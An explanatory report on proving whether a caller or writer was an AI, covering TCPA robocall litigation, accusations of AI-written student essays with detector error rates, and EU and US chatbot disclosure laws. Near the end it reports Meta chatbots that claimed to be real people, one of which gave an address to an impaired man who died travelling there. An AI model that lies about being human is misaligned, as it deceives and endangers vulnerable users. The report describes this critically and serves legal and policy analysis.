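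The legal question is whether anyone was speaking live, which differs from the question in a Turing test. A recording of a real saleswoman has a human voice, but the company still needs consent to play it because she is not speaking live. A plaintiff doesn't have to know whether the voice was synthetic or recorded, only that nobody was speaking on the line.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson that trial judges need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act, with three justices dissenting (*TCPA Tracker*, 2025). The decision probably matters little for AI voices, because "artificial voice" describes synthetic speech in ordinary English. A federal appeals court also said in 2023 that the term includes "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence".

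The FCC can relax the rule as well as interpret it. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reported in October that the agency was weighing a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to let political groups call cellphones with artificial or recorded voices without consent. If the FCC granted it, proving that a political caller was a machine would no longer win a case on that ground.

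### Describing the voice

A company facing one of these suits often asks the judge to dismiss it at the outset. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether they make the accusation plausible. Repeating the Act's wording does not count as a factual claim. The two sides have not yet exchanged documents, so much depends on what the plaintiff noticed.

In Blair v. Assurance IQ, decided in federal court in Washington state in October 2023, the plaintiff, Blair, received 12 unsolicited calls. He answered one, and three others left voicemails. He claimed that the voice on these four calls was prerecorded, since the speaker's tone, cadence and timing "sounded unnaturally perfect". The company objected that he had not explained what was unnatural. According to Faegre Drinker's *Washington Federal Court Finds Sufficient Allegations of Prerecorded Calls* (2023),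 the judge found this description sufficient at that stage of the case, but dismissed Blair's claim for triple damages.

Besides the sound of the voice, Blair had evidence from the voicemails' timing and content. They had arrived at exactly the same time on three separate days, and all three contained the same vague sales pitch. Manatt's *Timing, Content and 'Unnatural' Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* recounts that the judge called this "suspicious timing" and "generic content". The content is the better clue, because identical timing suggests that software dialed the number, but live telemarketers use dialing software too.

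Seven months earlier, the same court had rejected claims against the same company in Rogers v. Assurance IQ. The judge wrote that the allegations required "too many inferential leaps" and that the plaintiffs had left out information they already knew "without any discovery", according to TCPAWorld's *DEFENSE WINS FOUR CRITICAL ARGUMENTS IN MOTION TO DISMISS* (2023). Discovery is the later stage when each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath.

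A large number of calls does not make up for failing to describe them. Davis, who had defaulted on a loan, said that the lender Rockloans called her cellphone more than 150 times in three months after she withdrew her consent. The trial judge dismissed her suit because she had not shown that Rockloans used an automatic dialing system, which the Act also restricts. He had overlooked her separate claim about the voice, so the Ninth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, sent the case back. In November 2024 he dismissed that claim too, writing in *Davis v. Rockloans Marketplace, LLC* that a plaintiff should be able to describe the "tenor, nature, or circumstances" of the calls, or otherwise show that no live human was speaking. Davis had only repeated that the voice was artificial or prerecorded, according to Mondaq.

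The ruling does not establish that people made those calls. Davis may have heard many recordings, but she did not describe any of them. At $1,500 a call, that omission cost her a claim worth up to $225,000.

Requiring plaintiffs to describe the call filters out lawsuits that merely copy the statute, but it is a weak test of whether a machine was speaking. Plaintiffs' lawyers can learn which adjectives have worked before, and the adjectives contradict each other. Blair's caller sounded too perfect, while later plaintiffs complained of distorted audio or unnatural pauses. If both smooth and rough speech count as signs of a machine, almost any voice can qualify. Listeners in experiments also mistake many real human voices for AI.

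### From sound to circumstances

Later plaintiffs have done better by describing the calls as well as the voice. In Taylor v. Kin Insurance, decided in Illinois in June 2025, the plaintiff had two voicemails advertising home insurance. They were identical in tone, voice, content, style and file size, and neither mentioned her name. Other people had complained of the same calls. Klein Moynihan Turco's *Court Upholds TCPA Prerecorded Voice Claims* reports that the judge let the case proceed and noted that two or more facts consistent with a recording are usually enough.

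The matching file size is far better evidence than the sound of a voice, and anyone can check it without relying on the plaintiff's hearing. The size of an uncompressed sound file depends on its length, so equal sizes mean the two messages lasted equally long, to within a small fraction of a second. Suppose a live caller repeating a pitch varies by up to two seconds, and the phone system stores sound in slices of a fiftieth of a second. Two live messages would then match about one time in 100. If two copies of a recording match half the time, the likelihood ratio is 50, compared with about 2 for a listener who says a voice sounded like AI. These figures are invented, and the match would mean little if the voicemail system cut off every message at the same limit.

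In Newman v. Abstrakt Marketing Group (2026), the plaintiff described a voicemail as monotone and distorted, with no background noise and an abrupt ending. The judge gave more attention to the company's business. Abstrakt's website promoted "voicemail drops", software that leaves a recorded message when nobody answers, as a "must-have feature". The message also opened with "Hello" and no name.

TCPAWorld's *DENIED!* reports that the judge's reasoning about sound went further than Blair. A recorded message can be distorted or clear, and can have natural pauses and changes of tone, because real people record messages. Newman therefore did not need to claim that the voice sounded robotic. By the same logic, a company cannot defeat such a claim by showing that the voice sounded human.

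In Mayhew v. Home Care Pulse, a Kansas judge reached a similar result in June 2026 without any description of tone. Mayhew received 14 voicemails from one number over several months, all with the same generic survey invitation, and some began mid-sentence. TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* notes that the judge treated the cut-off messages as support for the claim, since a live caller would not normally start speaking mid-sentence. Software that starts playing a recording before the voicemail greeting has finished would cut off the beginning of the message.

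These circumstances all suggest a recording, because a recording is the same every time and cannot react. They are little help in identifying an AI that composes each sentence during the call.

### When the caller can hold a conversation

A conversational AI agent converts the recipient's speech to text, generates a reply and speaks it in a synthetic voice. It can use the recipient's name, answer questions and phrase its pitch differently in every call. Recordings of two such calls would not match, and neither call would start mid-sentence.

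Most complaints that mention AI still describe clumsier machines. *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (Levine, 2026) describes two proposed class actions from November 2026. In Baus v. Allstate, the plaintiff says that "Lisa with Consumer Insurance Association" called his home in November 2022 and offered savings on car insurance. He says he noticed unnatural pauses, out-of-place phrases and identical repeated questions. When a call failed, the voice said that the agent was busy and was named Allstate. InboundCD, which supplied sales leads to a local Allstate agency, admits calling him, but its lawyer denies that the voice was artificial or prerecorded. No court has ruled on the dispute.

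Baus's description fits a soundboard at least as well as it fits AI. A worker searching for the right clip would cause odd pauses, and pressing the same button twice would repeat a question word for word. The FCC would still consider the call unlawful without consent, because the customer heard recordings. Since a worker was on the line throughout, a company could believe that a soundboard call is live, so a denial like InboundCD's may be sincere and still legally wrong.

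The other Allstate suit, Fennessy v. Allstate, concerns a July 2026 voicemail from "Eliza with Allstate" about a quote the recipient had supposedly requested online. Other recent suits do not clearly distinguish AI voices from recordings. *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (Kalmowitz, 2026) uses both descriptions for calls in which a Massachusetts dealer allegedly kept asking a man to sell his car. *Credit One called noncustomers with a prerecorded AI voice* (Richards, 2026) reports a claim that the bank used "a recording or AI voice". This vagueness does not hurt the plaintiffs, because calls using either kind of voice require consent. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a Texas suit against law firms that allegedly used an AI-generated telemarketing campaign to find clients.

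A fluent agent makes it harder for a plaintiff to bring a case, a problem that these complaints mostly avoid. To get the company's records, a plaintiff must first survive the motion to dismiss, which requires describing something that suggests a machine. The better the agent imitates a person, the less there is to describe. The judge in Rogers could reasonably expect plaintiffs to know what they had heard. Someone who has talked to a convincing AI can report what it said without knowing it was a machine, and may never think of suing.

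The recipient may still find that other people report the same voice with the same name, as in Taylor, or that the company or its vendor advertises AI callers, much as Abstrakt advertised voicemail drops. The recipient can also ask a nonsensical question, which was among the more successful strategies in Jones and Bergen's text games, although companies can prepare their agents for it. Recording the call would preserve this evidence, but some states, including Washington, generally forbid people to record a call without everyone's consent.

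Judges could also ask for less at the start, for example by ordering the company to state under oath how it made the calls to this plaintiff and to produce the log for that one number. This would be a small burden on an honest company, and it would expose an AI caller that nobody could have recognized by ear. But damages of $500 a call already attract speculative suits, and a bare suspicion that a caller was AI would be easy to allege. A judge could address this by first requiring at least one outside fact, such as an advertisement or a second person's complaint.

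### What the company's records can prove

If a suit survives, the plaintiff soon needs more than an impression that the caller was a machine. In January 2026 a federal judge in California ruled for the debt collector Portfolio Recovery Associates without a trial, in *Wofford v. Portfolio Recovery Associates* (2026). Gail Wofford, who had no lawyer, had received hundreds of calls. She declared that she "[r]ecalled prerecorded messages", but a child had erased any that were on her answering machine. TCPAWorld's *NICE WIN!* (2026) reports that the judge refused to rely on her statement because she gave no details and had no supporting evidence.

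Wofford also cited public materials from LiveVox, which made the dialing system. Abstrakt's website had helped Newman early in his case, when he needed only a plausible claim. Wofford's case was at a later stage, when the judge asks whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, and a description of what a product can do does not show that the company used it on her.

Portfolio Recovery Associates won the other half of the case because a worker had to click to place each call, so the system did not count as an automatic dialer. But a worker can click to dial and then play a recording, so a plaintiff needs different records to prove that the voice was recorded than to prove that the dialing was automatic.

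The most direct evidence is the AI system's log. Software that holds conversations often keeps transcripts, timestamps and a record of the speech it generated. If the log contains a call to the plaintiff's number at the minute of the disputed call, nobody needs to judge the voice. A missing entry proves less, because the company may have used another vendor or deleted the records.

Comparing ordinary dialing logs with staffing records can also reveal that machines were speaking on some calls. If a log shows 40 conversations under way at 10:15 and the payroll shows six callers on shift, at least 34 of those calls had no live speaker, however human they sounded. A court would still want a record showing that the plaintiff's call was one of them.

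Recordings allow a similar test. Voice comparison software can't tell a person from a good clone of that person's voice, but here it would only need to determine whether the same voice appears in both calls. If "Lisa" spoke to two households at the same time in the same voice, at least one of them wasn't hearing her live. A shared name alone wouldn't prove this, since several workers can use the same alias.

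Contracts and invoices between a company and its call vendor are weaker evidence than logs. An invoice for minutes of synthetic speech shows that the company bought AI calls, but not who received them. A contract for live agents shows only what the vendor agreed to supply, and the vendor may have replaced its staff with software without telling the company. An executive who testifies that "all our callers are people" may therefore be honestly mistaken. Someone who ran the calling campaign is a better witness, and the plaintiff's lawyer can question that person about the logs.

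Records matter even more in a class action. Garvey's class covers 983 numbers, and a court could not sensibly ask every recipient what the voice sounded like. If they all received the same recording, one set of records proves for the whole class that the caller was a machine. Proof is harder when a company uses both human and AI callers, because the class needs a log showing which recipients heard which.

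OpenAI has itself faced such a suit. The National Law Review says the plaintiff faces "massive hurdles" but might succeed if OpenAI knew, or should have known, that customers were constantly using its products to violate the Act. Even when an AI company is not liable, its records may be the best proof that a caller was a machine, and a plaintiff can ask the court for them.

### Who placed the call, and who spoke first

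Proving that a machine called does not prove that the defendant is responsible for it. In March 2026 a Texas judge dismissed claims against the company Powur because the plaintiff had not plausibly connected it to the unidentified telemarketers who called about solar products, according to Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026). A lay witness can help show who is responsible, without judging the voice, by writing down the company name, the callback number and what the caller was selling. Baus learned the vendor's name from the Allstate agency that called him back.

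The order of events within a call can also matter. In Moore v. Farmers Group (2025), the plaintiff spoke to a live operator who tried to transfer him, and a recording then announced that his number was on the Do Not Call list. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* reports the court's holding that this did not violate the Act. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in January 2026 about a text message with a video that the recipient had to press to play. According to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026), the court held that the relevant provisions govern how someone makes or begins a call, and do not cover every artificial voice that accompanies one.

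A company could evade this reasoning by having a live worker say hello and then hand over to an AI clone of the same voice. Few recipients would notice the change, and a witness who did would have to remember when it happened. The company's log would show the time of the handover to the second.

### People taken for machines

The same records can clear a company whose caller was a person. If InboundCD's denial is true, Baus mistook a live telemarketer for a machine, and shift records or a recording of the telemarketer's side of the call could show this. But the calls took place four years before he sued, so the records may no longer exist.

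Courts seldom learn how often people mistake a human caller for a machine, since some suits fail before anyone examines the records and many others settle. Sales calls seem likely to produce such mistakes, because telemarketers read scripts, repeat questions and pause while their screens load. A foreign accent may add to suspicion, as it did in some listening experiments.

Software can also make a live person sound synthetic. Some call centers use it to alter their workers' accents during calls, so the customer hears generated speech although a person chooses every word. A recipient who says "that was an AI voice" would be right about the sound but wrong about who was speaking. The FCC's ruling could support either conclusion about such calls, since a person is speaking but the technology "artificially simulates a human voice". Even with a recording and a complete log, the judge would still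 have to decide what "artificial" means.

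## What happens when people's own work is judged to be AI-written?

When a teacher judges whether a student wrote an essay, the more harmful error is mistaking the student's work for a chatbot's. The student can lose a grade, a degree or the right to stay in the country, and because most students write alone, there is usually no log to show who wrote the essay. A telemarketer mistaken for a machine by a customer loses little, and the company's records may correct the mistake.

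### What teachers notice

Wraith, Carnegy and colleagues (2025), in *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?*, asked 28 clinicians who teach at Imperial College London to read four reflections each, short essays in which second-year students think over an experience on a hospital placement. A student had written the opening of every reflection, and either the same student or GPT-4 had written the rest. The clinicians knew that all four might come from students, all from AI, or some from each. Overall, they correctly identified 32 of 56 AI texts (a 57% hit rate) and called 12 of 56 student texts AI (a 21% false alarm rate).

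Their reasons suggest which students would be wrongly suspected. Many took spelling mistakes and clumsy sentences as signs that a student had written the text, and flawless prose as a sign of AI. Many also wondered whether a very good reflection came from a machine or an excellent student. Teachers who reason this way will tend to suspect their better writers, and a student who adds a few spelling mistakes to a chatbot's essay may escape suspicion.

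Other small studies disagree widely. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review, lists one in which 60 trainee teachers were 49.9% accurate on student essays and another in which 17 readers of admissions statements were 56% accurate. In a third, two readers identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Differences between individual readers probably explain some of this variation. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions officers at one university rated how likely it was that AI had written each of 100 application essays, half of them AI-written. Of the four officers who finished, most gave the AI essays higher ratings on average, but one rated nearly every essay 2 on a six-point scale and so would almost never accuse any applicant, honest or not.

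Some readers, such as the five frequent AI users described earlier, are far better at recognizing AI writing, and *Beyond Detection* (2026) argues that educators and students should learn the skill. But of the data science instructors interviewed for *Prompting the Professoriate* (2025), 57% were unsure or could not reliably tell whether a student had used a language model, and 18% thought it was pointless to try.

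Teachers did no better against older models. In UC San Diego's *ChatGPT Tricks Teachers*, high-school teachers shown a student essay and a ChatGPT essay side by side picked correctly about 70% of the time. Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, report the same figure from a 2023 experiment, in which 35 medical and humanities scholars identified ChatGPT's version of a German term paper in 48 of 69 rounds. Participants in these tests knew that each pair contained exactly one AI text, whereas a teacher with a pile of essays doesn't know how many are AI-written. In *Do teachers spot AI?* (2024), which mixed ChatGPT's texts in with student essays, neither 89 novice teachers nor 200 experienced ones could identify the ChatGPT texts, although experience seemed to help a little.

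In the most realistic test, at the University of Reading, researchers submitted ChatGPT's answers for real exam marking without telling the markers. According to *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence*, the answers earned grades equal to or higher than the students' own, and markers almost never flagged them. Some markers may have suspected AI but not reported it because they could not prove it, a caution that would also protect honest students. Teachers at work therefore probably make false accusations at a lower rate than the Imperial clinicians' 21%, since the clinicians had to judge every text.

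### Detection software

A teacher who suspects a student of using AI can cite detection software as evidence. Turnitin, known for its plagiarism checker, launched an AI detector that it said caught 97% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. *Reimagining pharmacology education* reports that Turnitin later admitted the false alarm rate could be up to four times higher in some cases. OpenAI withdrew its own detector within six months, after it caught 26% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones.

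Newer detectors do well on text that is wholly human or wholly AI. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that two of them, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged no research abstracts from 2013–2015, before language models were in use, but flagged 14.9% and 8.9% respectively of abstracts from 2023–2025. Some of those authors presumably used AI, and some of the flags may be false, but nobody can tell how many without knowing how each abstract was written. The same problem arises in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), where a detector flagged 6.6% of the text by students in the control group. The researchers suggest that some of these students secretly used AI, some flags were errors, and some people naturally write like a chatbot.

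An essay that a student writes and then tidies with AI is neither entirely human-written nor entirely AI-written. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that even minor AI improvements to human writing made detectors more likely to flag it. Whether such a flag is a false alarm depends on the university's rules. If students may use AI to correct their grammar, a detector can correctly identify AI use and still lead to a false accusation of misconduct.

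Some detectors misclassify non-native English writing at disproportionately high rates, according to research cited in *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing*. The paper also describes advice to combine software with academic judgment. This helps most if the teacher forms an opinion before seeing the score, because a teacher who already knows the software reported 100% will easily notice suspicious phrases.

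### How honest students come to be accused

Suppose students submit 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI. The table shows what would happen if a university acted on every flag from a detector with the rates Turnitin claimed, from the same detector with four times as many false alarms, or from teachers as accurate as Wraith and colleagues' clinicians.

| Who judges | Hit rate | False alarm rate | AI essays flagged | Honest essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
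|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, as claimed | 97% | 1% | 485 | 95 | 16% |
| Detector, more false alarms | 97% | 4% | 485 | 380 | 44% |
| Teachers | 57% | 21% | 285 | 1,995 | 88% |

Because most of the essays are honest, a false alarm rate of only 4% means that nearly half of the accused students are innocent.

A university could reply that AI now writes far more than 5% of essays. If AI wrote half of 10,000 essays, the detector with the 4% false alarm rate would flag 4,850 AI essays and 200 honest ones, so only 4% of its flags would be wrong. A panel would then have more reason to believe a flag, but an honest student's risk would still be 4% per essay. Over 40 essays, the chance of at least one false flag would be about 80% if the errors were independent. They probably are not, because a detector that reacts to a student's style will react to it again. The false flags would then fall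 repeatedly on fewer students, and a second flag would look like proof of habitual cheating.

### Two universities in court

Adelphi University in New York State and the University of Minnesota punish students if cheating is more likely than not, the standard lawyers call preponderance of the evidence. Minneapolis College (2026) uses the same standard, and its policy lets the instructor decide and the student appeal to the dean.

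Haishan Yang, a doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an exam in August 2024 that prohibited AI tools. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that the graders found his answers inconsistent with his earlier writing. They also put the questions to ChatGPT and found near-identical examples and phrasing in its answers. Minnesota Daily's *Ph.D. student sues UMN, files human rights complaint after AI plagiarism expulsion* adds that he had used an acronym absent from the preparatory reading. Yang denied the charge, saying that as a non-native speaker he used ChatGPT to check his grammar, but not for this exam.

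A hearing panel voted 5–0 against Yang and expelled him, according to the Minnesota Office of Administrative Hearings' *Order of Dismissal* (2025). He also lost his status as an international student. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. It trusted the graders' ability to identify AI writing, and pointed to irrelevant sources and missing citations in Yang's work and inconsistencies in his testimony.

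The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026. It asked whether substantial evidence supported the panel's finding, which is much easier to show than that the finding was correct. A federal judge had already dismissed Yang's due process suit in October 2025. The judge dismissed one of his claims for good, according to Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student’s AI Cheating Case* (2025). To win on that claim, Yang needed to show bad faith or a substantial departure from academic norms.

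Neither court measured how well the graders recognize AI writing. The graders' comparison with ChatGPT's answers is better evidence than their impressions, but its strength depends on how closely honest answers also resemble ChatGPT's, since students and chatbots learn the same standard material. Comparing other students' answers with ChatGPT's would show how close that resemblance is. Yang's advocate tried to generate ChatGPT answers during the hearing, but the chair stopped this because the panel "does not create new evidence". That rule is reasonable for a live hearing, but it gives universities a good reason to run such checks beforehand and share the results with the student.

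Adelphi University lost a court case over an essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student. Newsday reported that the university considered the essay "too advanced" for a first-year student, and that Newby attributed its style to his disabilities and the tutoring he received for them. According to the Nassau County Supreme Court's ruling, *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the professor gave the essay a zero and reported that Turnitin had scored it 100% AI-generated. By the professor's account, Newby denied using AI when questioned but said he had used Grammarly, a writing aid. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave a 0% chance that AI had written it.

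The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. The professor then emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to reach its own decision, and encouraged Newby to object again. Newby appealed, and the same officer denied the appeal.

In January 2026 the judge annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record. She held that the professor's email undermined the accusation, that the officer had failed to consider the other detectors' results, and that an appeal to the person who made the original decision was not meaningful. Adelphi had also denied Newby the adviser its own rules promised. The judge did not decide who wrote the essay, and the two scores of 0% could not prove that Newby did, since detectors also miss AI text. But an officer with one score of 100% and two of 0% needs a reason to rely on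 the 100%.

The two universities used the same standard of proof but got opposite results, largely because of procedure. Minnesota held a full hearing with cross-examination before imposing the most severe penalty available, while Adelphi required Newby to attend a workshop without giving him a proper hearing. A student challenging a teacher's impression in court is therefore more likely to win by showing that the university ignored evidence or broke its own rules than by showing that the teacher judged badly.

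An impression of quality mattered even more in a German case that Doru and colleagues mention. A Munich university rejected an essay in a master's application because it was "too well written", which made the university suspect AI, and the court sided with the university. Selective programs hope to attract people who write unusually well, so treating good writing as a sign of cheating is particularly risky for them.

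### What a teacher knows that a study participant does not

Universities have good reasons to act on suspicion. If the Reading results are typical, honest students compete for grades against machine-written answers that are at least as good as theirs. *Designing AI-resilient assessment in higher education* argues that an assessment no longer measures what students know when a language model can produce a passing submission without meaningful work by the student. If universities waited for certainty, they would let almost all machine-written work through, and employers and patients would have less reason to trust the degrees of students who did their own work.

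Teachers also have information that participants in most experiments lack. In *Generative AI tools in reflective essays*, teaching assistants on a first-year course flagged essays that seemed to have two authors. One assistant described a "posh" part that read like a postgraduate's work, next to a part that sounded like the student. This compares students' writing with their own, so it does not penalize everyone who writes well. Wraith and colleagues' clinicians could make a similar comparison with the student's opening, and their false alarm rate was still 21%. However, they had only a paragraph or so to compare with, by someone they had never taught. A teacher who has read a student's work all year should do better, though none of these experiments measured how much better.

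A student's style can change suddenly for innocent reasons, such as a tutor's help or more time spent on the essay. Earlier work is a reliable comparison only if the student wrote it. Yang's graders concluded that he had probably used ChatGPT to draft his practice answers as well. If so, a consistent style would not show that he wrote his other answers himself. Comparing against writing done under supervision avoids this problem.

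Questioning students about their essays, as in the viva voce that Turing knew, produces evidence that does not depend on style. If a student cannot explain an argument or say where a source came from, a panel has reason to doubt that the student wrote the essay. An anxious student may explain an honest essay badly, and one who has carefully studied a chatbot's essay may explain it well, but the second student has at least learned the material. The main obstacle is time. Questioning 500 students for 20 minutes each takes about 167 hours, so most large courses could question only those whom a teacher or a detector already suspects. Honest students with unusual styles would still be among the first questioned.

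## What do disclosure laws assume that users can notice?

When a law requires an AI to identify itself, disputes are usually about what users believed, because the company knows that it put a chatbot on its website. In a dispute over an essay, by contrast, often only the student knows who wrote it. Several disclosure laws require a notice only where an ordinary person would not recognize the machine or would take it for a human. A customer who says "I thought she was a real person" is mistaken, but the mistake is good evidence that the company broke the law, because these laws are meant to prevent that impression.

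### The European test

Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The later Digital Omnibus on AI amendments left that date in place, as Ravia and Hammer note in *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations* (2026). The article requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Providers are companies that develop an AI system and supply it under their own name. The duty does not apply if the use of AI is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances. It also does not apply to AI that the law authorizes for investigating crime, such as an undercover agent.

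The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the first exception. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A provider that relies on the exception must show that it applies. The provider must first work out who is likely to meet the system, including people it did not target, and then judge how informed and attentive an average member of that audience is. If the audience is likely to include children, older people or people with disabilities, the provider must expect less of the average member.

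The Commission interprets the exception as covering only cases where there is "almost no doubt left" that the other party is an AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people who know about chatbots may still not recognize one. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot does not if customers may take its replies for a person's.

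One prominent notice before the conversation usually satisfies the article, though companion apps and services such as financial advice will probably need reminders. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant". The system must also disclose what it is whenever a user asks or seems confused.

### The American tests

California's first bot law, from 2018, depends on intent, whether or not anyone noticed the bot. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* prohibits using a bot online with the intent to mislead a person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and so influence a sale or a vote. On this wording, a company could break the law even if its bot fooled nobody, but would not break it by fooling people accidentally. A customer's mistake is only indirect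 evidence of intent. An email in which a manager asks for a bot that customers will take for a person would be much better evidence.

California's law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026, does make disclosure depend on the user's impression. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a clear notice if a reasonable person using such a chatbot "would be misled to believe that the person is interacting with a human". If the operator knows that the user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is an AI and repeat the disclosure every three hours. The law does not cover bots used only for customer service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

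In September 2026, California added limits on how long minors can use chatbots and a duty to alert parents to threats of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). A California Assembly analysis of the bill lists the reasonable-person test as existing law.

Maine has had a similar test since September 2025 for businesses dealing with consumers. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) requires a business to give notice if its chatbot "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer" into thinking it is human. "May mislead" is easier to prove than California's "would be misled". Breaking the rule is an unfair trade practice.

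In Utah, a business generally has to disclose its use of AI only if the customer asks. The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires the question to be "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether the other party is a human or an AI. Members of licensed occupations must disclose at the start, but only in high-risk interactions such as medical advice. Until 2025, Utah's disclosure duties also covered dealings between businesses and with employees, according to Alston & Bird. Under the Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2026), mental health chatbots must identify themselves before a user can access their features.

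The Utah rule protects people who are already suspicious. Even Jones and Bergen's interrogators, whose task was to tell humans from machines, usually did not ask directly. A customer trying to return a pair of shoes has less reason to ask, and becomes less likely to ask as the imitation improves.

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, applies whether or not users would mistake the AI for a human. The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators to tell users at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, that they are not communicating with a human, and to repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues. Users cannot sue. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

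The table applies the laws to two invented products. One is a shop's support chatbot that many customers take for a person. The other is a companion app sold openly as an AI.

| Must the company give notice? | EU | California (companion law) | Maine | Utah | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support chatbot | Yes | No | Yes | If asked | No |
| Companion app, adult user | Yes | Probably not | Probably not | If asked | Yes |
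| Companion app, user known to be a minor | Yes | Yes | Probably not | If asked | Yes |

The European and Californian tests may lead to different results when a system leaves people unsure whether they are talking to a human or a machine. The EU provider must give notice because it is not obvious that the system is a machine. A Californian operator could argue that no notice is required, since someone who is unsure has not been misled.

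### People who believed it

American regulators acted on mistakes like these before any chatbot law existed. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused the dating company JDI Dating of sending new members messages from invented, computer-generated profiles. Members had to buy a subscription to reply. The only sign that a profile was fake was a small symbol that users were unlikely to notice or understand. The FTC brought the case partly under its general power to stop deception, and JDI paid $616,165 to settle it.

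Reuters reported in August 2025 that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who was cognitively impaired after a stroke, believed that a Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" was a real woman. Its messages said it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died. The chat had opened with a notice that the messages were generated by AI, but the first few replies pushed it off the screen.

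Under California's test, a company could argue that a reasonable person would not have made his mistake. The Commission's guidelines, however, require providers whose systems are open to the public to allow for users like him, and require a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI when someone asks. WIRED reporters had already found that Meta's chatbots would not do this. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2025), when the reporters asked a chatbot named Max whether it was an AI, it replied, "I'm the real deal, baby!" Meta pointed out that it labels the chats as AI-generated.

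Even where the user's impression is the legal question, one mistaken user proves less than it seems to. A regulator who picks a user at random is eight times as likely to find one who believed the chatbot was human if it misleads 40% of its users as if it misleads 5%. But people who complain are not a random sample, and in California they stand to gain at least $1,000. A chatbot that misleads only 1% of a million users has still fooled 10,000 people, so ten sincere complaints would be almost no evidence of the share of users it misleads.

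A chat log is often better evidence than later testimony of whether a user thought he was talking to a person. A user who asks a chatbot where it went to school or suggests meeting for coffee is showing that he believes it is human, although some users will be playing along.

### Surveys of impressions

Courts have long used surveys to find out what impression a product or advertisement makes. In American trademark cases, a researcher typically shows people a product and asks who they think makes it. A control group sees a version without the disputed feature. Some people in the control group also give the wrong answer because they are guessing or not paying attention, so the researcher subtracts their share from the test group's. The remaining share doesn't have to be a majority. In *Novartis v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck* (2002), a federal appeals court accepted a survey in which the name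 of a heartburn medicine misled about 15% of people. The FTC's policy on deception likewise requires only that a practice mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

European courts rely on surveys less. The AI Act's wording comes from EU consumer law, and the Court of Justice used nearly the same words in *Gut Springenheide* (1998), a dispute over whether the label on a box of eggs exaggerated how much grain the hens ate. The Court held that a national court could commission a survey if it had particular difficulty deciding whether the label was misleading. But under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, the average-consumer test is not a statistical test, so a survey can inform a judge's decision but does not settle it.

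A researcher surveying a shop's chatbot could recruit people who resemble the shop's customers, including older ones, and ask them to do something ordinary, such as return a parcel, without mentioning AI. Half of them, chosen at random, would use the chatbot as it is, and the other half would use the same chatbot with a prominent notice at the start. Afterwards the researcher would ask an open question about how the conversation went, then ask who or what answered them, offering "a person", "an automated system" and "not sure" in random order. For a voice agent, the researcher would make real phone calls and ask these questions as soon as each call ended.

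Suppose 46% of 400 people who get no notice say they dealt with a person, compared with 12% of 400 people who get one. The missing notice then accounts for a difference of 34 percentage points, give or take about six. That would be strong evidence that the chatbot misleads people and that a notice would largely prevent it.

Unlike a Turing test, the survey does not tell people to look for a machine, and it needs no human agent for comparison. If a customer assumes that everyone is human, her answers provide no evidence of what she is talking to, but the chatbot has still misled her. The false alarm rate therefore does not matter here, though it is important when a listener's opinion is used as evidence of what a caller was.

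The choice of participants can decide a survey's result. Students were better than online workers at recognizing every system that Jones and Bergen tested, so a company would have reason to survey young people who use chatbots daily, and a plaintiff to survey retirees. In the EU, the right sample is the audience that the provider could reasonably foresee. Researchers there can test a chatbot without a notice because the AI Act exempts systems used solely for research. The Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation.

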